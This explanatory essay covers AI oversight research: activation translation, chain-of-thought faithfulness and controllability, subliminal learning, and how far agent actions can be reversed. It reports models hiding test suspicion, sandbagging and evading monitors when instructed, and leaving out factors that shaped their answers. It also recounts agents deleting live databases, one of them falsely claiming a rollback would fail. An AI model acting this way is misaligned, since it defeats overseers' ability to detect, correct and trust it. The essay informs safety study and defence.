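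An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a vector of this kind where a word should be. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on pieces of text together with summaries by another Claude model, which guess what a model would be thinking about at the point where the text stops. After this stage, the reconstructed vectors capture about 30% to 40% of the variation among the originals. Further training raises that to between 60% and 80%. (A score of 0% would mean doing no better than guessing the average vector every time.)

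The translations helped Anthropic understand Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations kept referring to Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

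The translations also revealed suspicions that the model hadn't written down. In one test, Claude learned that an engineer called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it a chance to blackmail him. In the example Anthropic describes, Claude did not blackmail him and never mentioned that the situation might be a test. A translation of its vectors read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". On ten of 16 tests, the translations showed signs of such suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

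This is good evidence that readable reasoning can leave out something important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked that the translations meant something. When they altered the model to make it more or less suspicious, the translations changed in the expected direction. In another experiment, when Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the translation to refer to a mouse, turned the change back into a vector and added it to the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

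### Why a plausible translation may be wrong

A translation can earn a high reward without being true, because the training checks only whether the reconstructor can recover the vector. Suppose the model is reading about a Korean dynasty and the verbaliser names a king whom the text never mentions. The name is wrong, but it helps the reconstructor produce the right vector because it indicates that the subject is Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a false but related claim from a translation damaged the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one. They also found that the verbaliser made false claims about as often at the end of training as at the start.

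The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) reports that the translations were right about general topics around 64% of the time, but about specific details such as quotations and numbers only 24% of the time. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens. That would help an auditor find out whether a model is thinking about tests, but it is a poor way to find out which server an agent plans to attack. The accuracy figures also come from claims about the text the model was reading, which people can check in a way that they can't check claims about its intentions.

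A description can also identify a vector without explaining what it represents. In a similar system by Chalnev, the descriptions picked out the right vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simpler tools, trained to detect one property at a time, did better at classifying the same vectors. With enough training, the two copies might develop a private code, in which ordinary words carry information that the reconstructor can use but a person would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by rewording the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstruction was barely worse, so they found little sign of a code so far.

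Even with these faults, the translations can help investigators. Anthropic asked AI auditors to investigate a model it had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring and conceal this. Auditors that had the translations but not the training data found the underlying cause in 12% of attempts, according to The Decoder. Auditors using other tools, also without the training data, almost never did. But a monitor that missed the cause 88% of the time could not replace readable reasoning.

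The computation needed for translation is another obstacle. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each vector. If a model replaced 1,000 tokens of written reasoning with 1,000 vectors, translating them all would take about 500,000 tokens, far more than the model had saved. A monitor could translate only a sample, but it might miss the vector that mattered. This happened in the blackmail test, where the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each long response. The model's suspicions appeared more often in its written reasoning than in the translations.

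Anthropic has also tested the method on models that learned to reason in words. The first stage of training the verbaliser relies on summaries of the text that comes before each vector. A model that reasoned through a long chain of vectors would write no text for most of that chain, so researchers would need another way to train the verbaliser. Until they find one, the success with Claude is weak evidence that people could follow a model that had stopped using words.

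## Whether written reasoning shows why a model acted

For now, monitors depend mainly on what a model writes. Testing whether that text gives the model's real reasons is hard, because researchers have no record of those reasons to compare it with. Many work around this by giving the model a reason themselves.

### Hints slipped into the question

The tests of looped models used hints, such as a user's guess at the answer, and then checked whether the chain of thought stated that the model had relied on them.

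Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had already used hints in this way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They found that a model can leave out information that influenced its answer, even when nobody has given it an incentive to hide it.

Models differ greatly in how often they mention a hint that influenced their answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added hints to exam questions. When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning.

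If a model mentions 59% of the hints it uses, that might be enough to catch a habit. A model that relied on a forbidden hint ten times, with a 41% chance of leaving it out each time, would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of never mentioning it. But this assumes the omissions are random, and they may not be. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. At a rate of 2%, a model that used ten hints would have about an 82% chance of mentioning none of them. A monitor could therefore detect one kind of influence reliably and miss another almost every time.

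*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also give misleading reasons on standard tests, where nobody has planted a hint. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. One way to detect misleading reasons is to ask opposite questions. If a model answers yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", and gives a plausible argument each time, the arguments probably did not decide the answers.

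### Whether the model needed to write anything

Korbak objects that tests like these tend to use questions a model can answer without its chain of thought. Scott Emmons and colleagues made the same objection to the earlier failures in their July 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. The model could settle on the hinted answer within its layers and then write a justification for it. They argued that a monitor can rely on a model's chain of thought when the model needs it to reach its answer.

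Their experiments supported this. For example, they tested whether a model could hide its reasoning about a particular topic, and the monitor caught it always or nearly always. If they are right, the failures with hints are less worrying for safety, since the worst harms would probably take long planning.

### Reasons missing from reasoning that the model needed

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) replied in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model may need to write to reach its answer without needing to write about what the monitor is looking for. They propose four levels of necessity. In their example, a model diagnoses patients and a monitor has to tell whether a patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

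- **Level 0:** The model could reach the diagnosis without writing anything, so its reasoning may be a justification it adds afterwards.
- **Level 1:** The model has to write to reach the diagnosis, perhaps to convert laboratory results into familiar units. Once it has done that, it can take age into account in a single pass and never mention it.
- **Level 2:** The model can't take age into account separately from its written reasoning. Age might tilt many small judgements along the way, though no sentence has to be about age.
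- **Level 3:** The model has to spend at least a certain number of passes in a row mainly on age.

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at level 3 if there are enough passes, though they haven't tested this. They think Emmons and colleagues very probably ran their experiments at that level, which would explain the good results.

The levels apply to misbehaviour too. An agent may have to write several pages to discover that a programming task is too hard for it. If it then cheats by copying the expected test results into its code, that takes almost no thought. This is a level 1 case, because the agent needed its chain of thought for the task but not for the cheating. A monitor therefore can't count on seeing a plan to cheat.

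To measure how much the reasoning leaves out, Bürger and colleagues compare how often it uses a factor with how often the factor must have mattered. Wang and colleagues made the same adjustment in their tests of looped models. In simplified notation:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

score = m / R, or 1 if that is smaller

Here p₁ is the chance of a correct diagnosis when the patient's record includes the factor, p₀ is the chance when the researchers remove it, and m is the share of correct answers whose reasoning uses the factor.

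Suppose a model gets a case right in 50% of attempts when the record gives the patient's sex, and in 40% when it doesn't. R is then (50 − 40)/50, or 20%. If the reasoning uses the patient's sex in only 2% of the correct answers, the score is 2%/20%, or 0.1.

R is a lower bound, because the model may also have relied on the patient's sex in correct answers it could have reached without it. The score may therefore be too high. This means a score well below 1 is strong evidence that the written reasoning leaves something out, but a score of 1 doesn't prove that the reasoning is complete.

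To make sure that the model needed its reasoning, Bürger and colleagues then had it answer without a chain of thought and kept only the cases in which it had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly. They also ignored any factor that changed the success rate by eight percentage points or less. Another model judged whether each chain of thought used a factor or merely repeated it from the record, and its judgments matched human labels about 93% to 95% of the time.

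The clearest result came from a test in which the model Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. Among the correct answers that needed reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and a record entry about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never used either one. In a second medical test, with 48 possible diseases, the reasoning also left out much of the influence of age and sex.

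These factors might have affected the answer only after the reasoning was finished. To check, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, cut it off where the model had settled on an answer, and then added the patient's sex. This had about 7% of the effect of including it from the start. Adding the thyroxine entry late had about 14% of its full effect. So most of the influence came through the written reasoning, though a reader could follow every sentence without noticing it.

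This is good evidence against the idea that a model's reasons appear in the text whenever the model needs the text. It is weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour, because the tasks were harmless and nobody gave the models a reason to hide anything. The models were also small, with at most 31 billion weights, because the method requires thousands of attempts for every factor. The experiment shows only the minimum number of answers a factor influenced, so it can't identify which patients' diagnoses depended on that factor.

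The result matters most for faults that slightly bias many judgements, as the patient's sex did. A recruitment model that favours men, or a research assistant that goes easy on its developer's products, could have this kind of fault. A long and complicated theft is more likely to need sustained reasoning about the theft itself. Nobody has measured whether most of the actions that would be dangerous involve slight bias or sustained reasoning.

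### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI had already built a broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), it contains 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, which fall into three groups:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
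- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires a certain theorem, and ask whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome tests ask whether the monitor can predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the score multiplies two rates, the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 of 100 cheats and clears 90 of 100 honest attempts scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest attempts. Bürger and colleagues leave the second rate out of their score because their experiments can't show that a factor played no part in an answer. A model could therefore score perfectly by calling every fact in the record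 important.

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Monitorability generally improved as models reasoned for longer. But it was very low in one test that looked for reasoning about whether to flatter the user.

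Larger models can do more computation within their layers for each word they write, which might make them harder to monitor. To test this, OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much computing in its initial training as the smallest, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A developer who chooses the small model must either use more computing for each answer or accept slightly worse answers, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

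A monitor can also get more information by asking a follow-up question, such as whether the model made meaningful use of the hint. This helped most when the model had reasoned little the first time. The extra information came mainly from the model's reasoning about the follow-up question, and its direct reply was less useful. A company could therefore save the method for suspicious cases, when it can use more compute for reasoning.

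OpenAI also examined two of its large reward-based training runs. Monitorability rose early and then changed little, which suggested that further training of this kind wouldn't necessarily reduce it. OpenAI warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

### Whether a model can control its own reasoning

Most of these failures came from models that nobody had told to hide anything. A model that could decide what appears in its reasoning would be a more serious problem. Researchers use the term "chain-of-thought controllability" for how well a model can change the form or content of its written reasoning when told to. They test this with harmless instructions, because current models rarely have a harmful plan of their own to conceal. For example, they might ask a model to solve a genetics problem without writing the word "chromosome" in its reasoning, or to reason only in lower-case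 letters.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time on more than 13,000 such tasks. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

In tests run with OpenAI, Yueh-Han Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) report that reasoning models followed instructions about how to write their final answers much more often than similar instructions about their chains of thought (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 61.9% of its final outputs but only 2.7% of its chains of thought. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points. Models also had less control over their chains of thought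 on harder problems and when they needed the reasoning to get the answer right.

OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a secret plan out of it either. Controllability also fell as models reasoned for longer, which seemed reassuring too. In one small model, it fell by more than a factor of ten during reward-based training. Larger models had somewhat more control, but the effect levelled off.

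OpenAI also cautioned that it didn't know why controllability was so low, or whether it would stay low as models improved. The instructions were only a stand-in for real concealment, and OpenAI said the tests might overestimate or underestimate how much control models have. It described the tests as an early warning and promised to report the results for its future models.

The warning came six months later in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Models find longer reasoning harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. In those between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own version of the test and found a rise from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra, although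 Astra's control also weakened considerably over longer reasoning.

Astra's control over its reasoning also grew during reward-based training, whereas earlier models' control had declined. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning, which is the kind of pressure Baker and colleagues had warned about. It also doesn't attribute the change to Astra's architecture. It found that this control rose along with the model's ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning.

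Some kinds of control over reasoning are more worrying than others. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, October 2026) compared how well 12 models followed instructions to leave something out of their reasoning, add something to it or change its style. Models that were good at adding things were usually good at changing style too, but often worse at leaving things out. Being good at leaving things out sometimes went with lower monitorability, while the other two abilities more often went with higher monitorability. An average across all three can therefore hide how good a model is at leaving things out, which is the ability that matters most for monitoring.

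That offers little reassurance about Astra. OpenAI says the model's control increased across all eight types of instruction it tested, not only for tricks such as writing in lower case, and the test suite includes instructions to avoid particular words. Twelve models are also too few to settle how each kind of control affects monitoring.

### GPT-6 Astra under ordinary conditions

High controllability shows only that a model could shape its reasoning if it had a reason to. OpenAI therefore also ran the tests that Guan and colleagues developed, without telling Astra to hide anything or giving it an incentive to.

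A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. At the medium reasoning setting, Astra scored lower than Sol in almost every test. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also wrote no reasoning, or almost none, more often than Sol did.

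This fits the argument about necessity, because Astra can also do much more than Sol without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models on mathematics problems without written reasoning, measuring difficulty by how long a problem takes a person. Sol could solve half of the problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, while Astra could solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would exaggerate the increase.

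Even when Astra reasoned at length, it remained harder to monitor than Sol on some tests, including one involving destructive actions. In another, the prompt included a patient's opinion about a health question. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for them. This resembles the thyroid result, in a much more capable model, although OpenAI didn't check whether Astra needed its reasoning to reach those answers.

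A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of the improvement was real, such as in the health test and one other, where Astra's final answers acknowledged the outside influence more often. OpenAI attributes some of the other gains to the monitor's mistakes in assessing Sol. But a monitor with access to everything, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

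The UK AI Security Institute found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. The institute could still usually follow the reasoning, and it expected some of the unclear phrases to make sense in context. So Astra would probably meet a requirement to reason in readable language most of the time, even though a monitor can learn less from its reasoning than from Sol's.

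### GPT-6 Astra under instructions to hide

OpenAI also tested how well monitoring would work if a model tried to defeat it. Astra's results mostly show what it can do when told to, and they don't show how often it would try to hide something in normal use.

In one test, OpenAI told Astra and Sol to deliberately do badly on an exam about dangerous knowledge. This is called sandbagging, and it could lead a developer to release a model without the precautions it needs. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In a programming version of the test, the monitor caught none of Astra's.

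Checking the model's answers as well doesn't help much, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one. The first stage of OpenAI's normal monitoring caught almost none of the deliberate exam mistakes by either model. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Harmful actions are easier to spot. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and counted how many of the successful attacks a monitor caught by reading only Astra's reasoning. The monitor caught all of them when OpenAI said nothing about monitoring. It caught substantially fewer when OpenAI mentioned that a monitor was reading the reasoning, and fewer still when OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing. A monitor that could also see the actions caught every attack in all three conditions.

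The middle result matters most because nobody had asked Astra to evade anything. OpenAI had told Astra to carry out the attack, so the test doesn't show that Astra would attack a system unprompted. But a model in ordinary use may well know that someone is monitoring it, since developers discuss their monitoring in public. Tests that don't mention a monitor may make the reasoning look more reliable than it would be in practice. In the exam, though, telling Astra about the monitor made little difference unless OpenAI also told it to avoid detection.

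In another set of tests, OpenAI gave Astra a normal programming job and a secret task that would sabotage the company's safeguards. Astra was much better than Sol at getting such tasks past a monitor that saw only its reasoning. A specialised monitor that saw everything caught nearly all of these tasks. OpenAI's normal monitoring system did less well because it sometimes gave incidents too low a priority to alert the security team.

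The most encouraging result came from tasks that need a lot of written reasoning. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve and told it to solve them secretly while doing other work. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor looking for unrelated mathematics always detected this. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't carry out long reasoning encoded in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't require a chain of thought.

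This supports Emmons and colleagues, but in the mathematics test, the written reasoning was itself the forbidden activity. As Korbak and colleagues warn, an agent planning a theft might write down only the harmless part, such as notes on how a company's servers connect. Astra can also do a wider range of tasks than Sol without writing out its reasoning, so the limit leaves out more tasks.

### Better behaved and harder to monitor

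OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less monitorable than Sol but better aligned, meaning less likely to break safety and security rules. OpenAI gave this as its reason for releasing the model. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from its employees' work, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. These were responses that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission.

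Both findings can be true, because a model can misbehave less often and also reveal less when it does. But they are not independent. If Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect, some of the drop in flags may come from missed cases. Suppose both models misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 73 of Sol's cases but only 34 of Astra's. The reported figures would be the same, even though Astra misbehaved just as often as Sol.

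This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since people can see a deleted file or a disabled safeguard without reading any reasoning, and OpenAI's monitor also has access to the model's actions. The figures are much less informative about deception and sandbagging, where the monitor depends more on the model's reasoning. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it may have behaved better because it suspected a test. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, though either model may have had suspicions it didn't write down.

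The UK AI Security Institute's work shows that the reasoning can still be valuable. In simulated security exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of its task. The institute examined a group of runs that were more likely to produce such attacks. In every one, Astra considered the task's scope in its reasoning, though it often then exceeded that scope. A monitor reading the reasoning would have been warned that Astra might go out of scope, and would sometimes have had good evidence that it had not just misunderstood its instructions.

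### Traits that pass through harmless text

Monitoring assumes that a careful enough reader could find what matters in the text. Research on subliminal learning suggests that some text can affect another model in ways that no reader would notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, studied distillation, a common technique in which developers train one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. Their main experiment worked like this:

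1. They took a model and gave it a trait, for example by telling it to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. They removed anything that was not in the right format or might refer to the trait.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

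*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the study, reports that the student named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the trait had no such effect.

Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure code, which was already known to make a model behave badly in many other situations. The teacher then wrote out its reasoning on primary-school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that led to correct answers and showed no sign of bad behaviour. A student trained on this text gave harmful responses to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Some of its responses recommended murder or endorsed wiping out humanity.

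Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait in the training data by reading many examples and using other models to classify the data, but neither method worked reliably. The trait also failed to pass between models with different starting weights. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. The trait did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI built them from the same starting weights. If the numbers had contained an ordinary message about owls, any capable student should have been able to learn it.

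A mathematical result helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then shifts the teacher's weights slightly. This slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including its numbers. Cloud and colleagues prove that if the student takes one small enough training step towards imitating any of that output, its weights won't move against the teacher's shift and will almost always move partly in the same direction. The student therefore tends to pick up the shift's other effects, such as a liking for owls. A student with different starting weights needs different adjustments to produce the same numbers, so it doesn't pick up the trait. The proof covers only one tiny step, while real training takes many.

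Researchers don't yet know how far the effect extends. According to Nature Asia, the traits were simple and the mechanism remains unclear. The effect was also less consistent in openly available models, where some animals produced no effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it in its title to LoRA, a form of training that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. The paper also points out that OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the training service where researchers had found the effect most reliably, which makes the cause harder to establish.

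When Cloud and colleagues put the same numbers into a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model didn't acquire the trait, so subliminal learning doesn't show that AI agents can send each other secret messages. The risk arises when developers train a model on text that a model wrote. They often do this, for example by letting a model attempt many problems and then training on its successful solutions. Requiring this text to be readable would not make it safe to train on, even if somebody checked every line. The developer would also need to know which model wrote it and whether that model was well behaved at the time.

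## How much of what an AI agent does can be undone

Because a monitor can miss misbehaviour even in readable text, people will sometimes learn what an agent did only from its effects. Whether they can then put things right depends on the action. Waghmare and Sufi built a rating system around their three requirements for exact restoration (a full record, the power to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change). Software can use it to decide, before an agent acts, whether a person should approve the action. It has five classes, which they applied to 536 software tools:

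| Class | What recovery takes | Everyday example | Suggested rule | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Looking up a train time | Act freely | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Booking a hotel room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 3.4% |
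| R3, hard to recover | Another person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to her account | Ask every time | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing a customer list to a stranger | Never act without approval | 21.5% |

If an action has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. Booking the hotel room is R2, but it becomes R4 if the agent also sends the hotel a guest's medical history.

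The classes don't measure harm. A thank-you email is R4, because the recipient can't unread it, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone. Cancelling a passenger's flight could be R2 if the airline will rebook her for a fixed fee, but she might still miss a funeral. Waghmare and Sufi therefore want developers to use the classes alongside limits on how much damage an agent can do.

### Counting tools and counting actions

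The 536 tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. A tool might read a file or send a message, for example. Most of the tools only read data. Of the 203 that can change something, 115 (about 57%) are R4.

These figures are a poor guide to how often agents take irreversible actions. Suppose an agent has four tools for reading documents and one for sending email. A fifth of its tools are R4, but if it reads 199 documents and sends one email, only one action in 200 is irreversible. The ratings are also based on the broadest thing each tool can do. A tool that edits files, for example, changes nothing when an agent uses it only to preview an edit.

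Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents. Most of the actions were low-risk and reversible, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible, such as messages to external recipients. But software engineering dominated the sample, and programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their work. The share of irreversible actions could grow as agents do more in sales or medicine. Even a small share can add up. If one action in 200 were irreversible, a company whose agents took 100,000 actions a day would have 500 irreversible ones each day.

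The kind of job matters, as Waghmare and Sufi's own data show. They applied their rules to 1,209 recorded test runs in which nobody was attacking the agent. Nearly all were customer-service jobs for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The rules would have stopped 1,904 of the agents' 8,761 tool calls for approval, about 22%. Of the 770 runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause. A company that wanted a person to approve everything from R2 upwards would therefore interrupt most of these jobs at least once.

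Some actions that look like reading can also give information away. When an agent opens a web page, it sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and an attacker might trick the agent into putting a password in that address. Waghmare and Sufi's rules treat such a request as a possible leak once the agent has read any data. In recorded attacks, the rules would have stopped all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify. A simpler rule that stopped only actions that change something would have caught 18, missing the other 11 only because it doesn't treat web requests as possible leaks.

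### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are drafts. Waghmare and Sufi, who work at Two Much Labs, the Singapore company behind the system, used AI to help write them. To check the drafts, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools. For most, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. He left two tools undecided for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the drafts for 75 of the other 148 tools. He rated 67 as harder to reverse than the drafts did, and six as easier.

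The match of 51% partly reflects how the researchers chose the sample. It included every tool in R1 and R2, which turned out to be the most disputed classes. Weighting each class by its size in the full list would give a match of about 74%.

The disagreement over R1 matters most to anyone who wants an exact undo. The draft put 31 tools in that class, and Sufi agreed about only one. He moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Sufi is a single reviewer who helped write the system, so his judgments can't settle which ratings are right, but they suggest that a tool's ordinary undo command often doesn't restore the earlier state exactly.

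Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an effect. Suppose an agent moves a meeting to Thursday and the calendar emails all the guests. Under the draft rules, a reviewer would rate the calendar change and ignore the email as incidental. A stricter reviewer would also count the email, and would call the action irreversible because the guests have read it. A developer who reports that 90% of an agent's actions are reversible would have to say which rule it followed.

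### When an undo destroys later work

Even with a perfect copy of the earlier state, putting it back can do damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a file in which an agent edited one paragraph and another writer later edited a different one. They compared three ways to reverse the agent's edit:

- Restoring the whole saved file removed the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's work.
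- Restoring the file only if nobody had changed it since kept the later work but left the agent's edit in place.
- Comparing the saved file, the agent's version and the current version made it possible to remove only the agent's edit.

Each result held in all four versions of the test. When the second writer had changed the same line as the agent, even the third method left the file unchanged, so a person would have to choose which words to keep.

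They found similar problems in Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their code. In one test, an agent recorded a change and then a colleague recorded another. A standard undo command, which takes back the latest change, removed the colleague's change from the history and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. In another test, the agent recorded a change while Git was partway through merging two sets of edits. The undo restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way. A programmer who carried on could then record the result as an ordinary change, and the history would no longer show where half of it came from.

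In a database test, an AI agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action deleted the table, including the new row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a developer who compared only the before and after states would have counted the undo as a success. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend checking whether an undo both removes the mistake and keeps the legitimate work that followed.

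The same action can also be reversible on one computer and not on another. When an agent closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the draft in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. A developer can't classify how reversible "close tab" is without knowing where the text is stored.

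Waghmare and Sufi used artificial files and chose their tests to check particular claims about recovery. Their results show that an undo can fail in these ways, but not how often it does.

### Rollback in research on agents

Research on agents has paid little attention to rollback. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, found some form of it in only 27. The survey gives no separate counts for correcting an agent's own records, compensating for half-finished jobs, and reversing completed effects on the world, but it describes the last as the rarest and most important.

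The count of 27 is uncertain. When two people independently labelled a sample of the works, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 that at least one of them had marked as involving rollback. But the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback and deletion, so a narrow search is unlikely to explain the shortage. Interest is growing, with the share of works involving rollback rising from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026. However, none of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeded after an agent's records became corrupted, or what it cost.

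Even an agent's own records can be hard to correct, because the agent may already have acted on them. The survey describes DeepScientist, a research agent that stores its findings and uses them to choose further experiments over a month. If an early finding is wrong, deleting it doesn't recover the time spent on experiments based on it. The agent would also have to find every later conclusion that relied on the mistake, and its developers haven't shown that it can.

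### Two deleted databases

Commercial products often have backups that research papers don't mention. Two well-known failures show that recovery depends heavily on where those backups are kept and whether anyone tries to use them.

The first happened in July 2025 at Replit, a company whose AI agent writes and runs software for its users. The agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a freeze when he had told it not to touch anything. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin tried anyway, and on 19 July he wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work", in a post quoted in a news report kept by the AI Incident Database.

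Accounts differ slightly about how Lemkin got the data back. Fortune says he recovered it manually. Lemkin says he used the rollback, and Vanlightly agrees in *Remediation*. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that explicitly includes database changes, which supports Lemkin's version. Whichever is right, the agent's statement was false, and Lemkin might have given up on recoverable data if he had believed it. People need to learn what an undo covers from its documentation, or preferably from a test, before they have to rely on it.

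An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a permanent deletion as safe. This happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. An agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command to Railway, its cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

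The agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that it assumed belonged only to the test environment. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that Railway asked for no confirmation, and that the agent used an access token with much broader powers than the token's intended purpose required.

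PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its live data, so one command deleted both. Jacobs reported at the time, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, that the newest surviving copy was three months old. The company's founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and email confirmations. Meanwhile, some rental firms couldn't find the records of people who had arrived to collect a car, and restoring every booking the next day wouldn't have helped those people.

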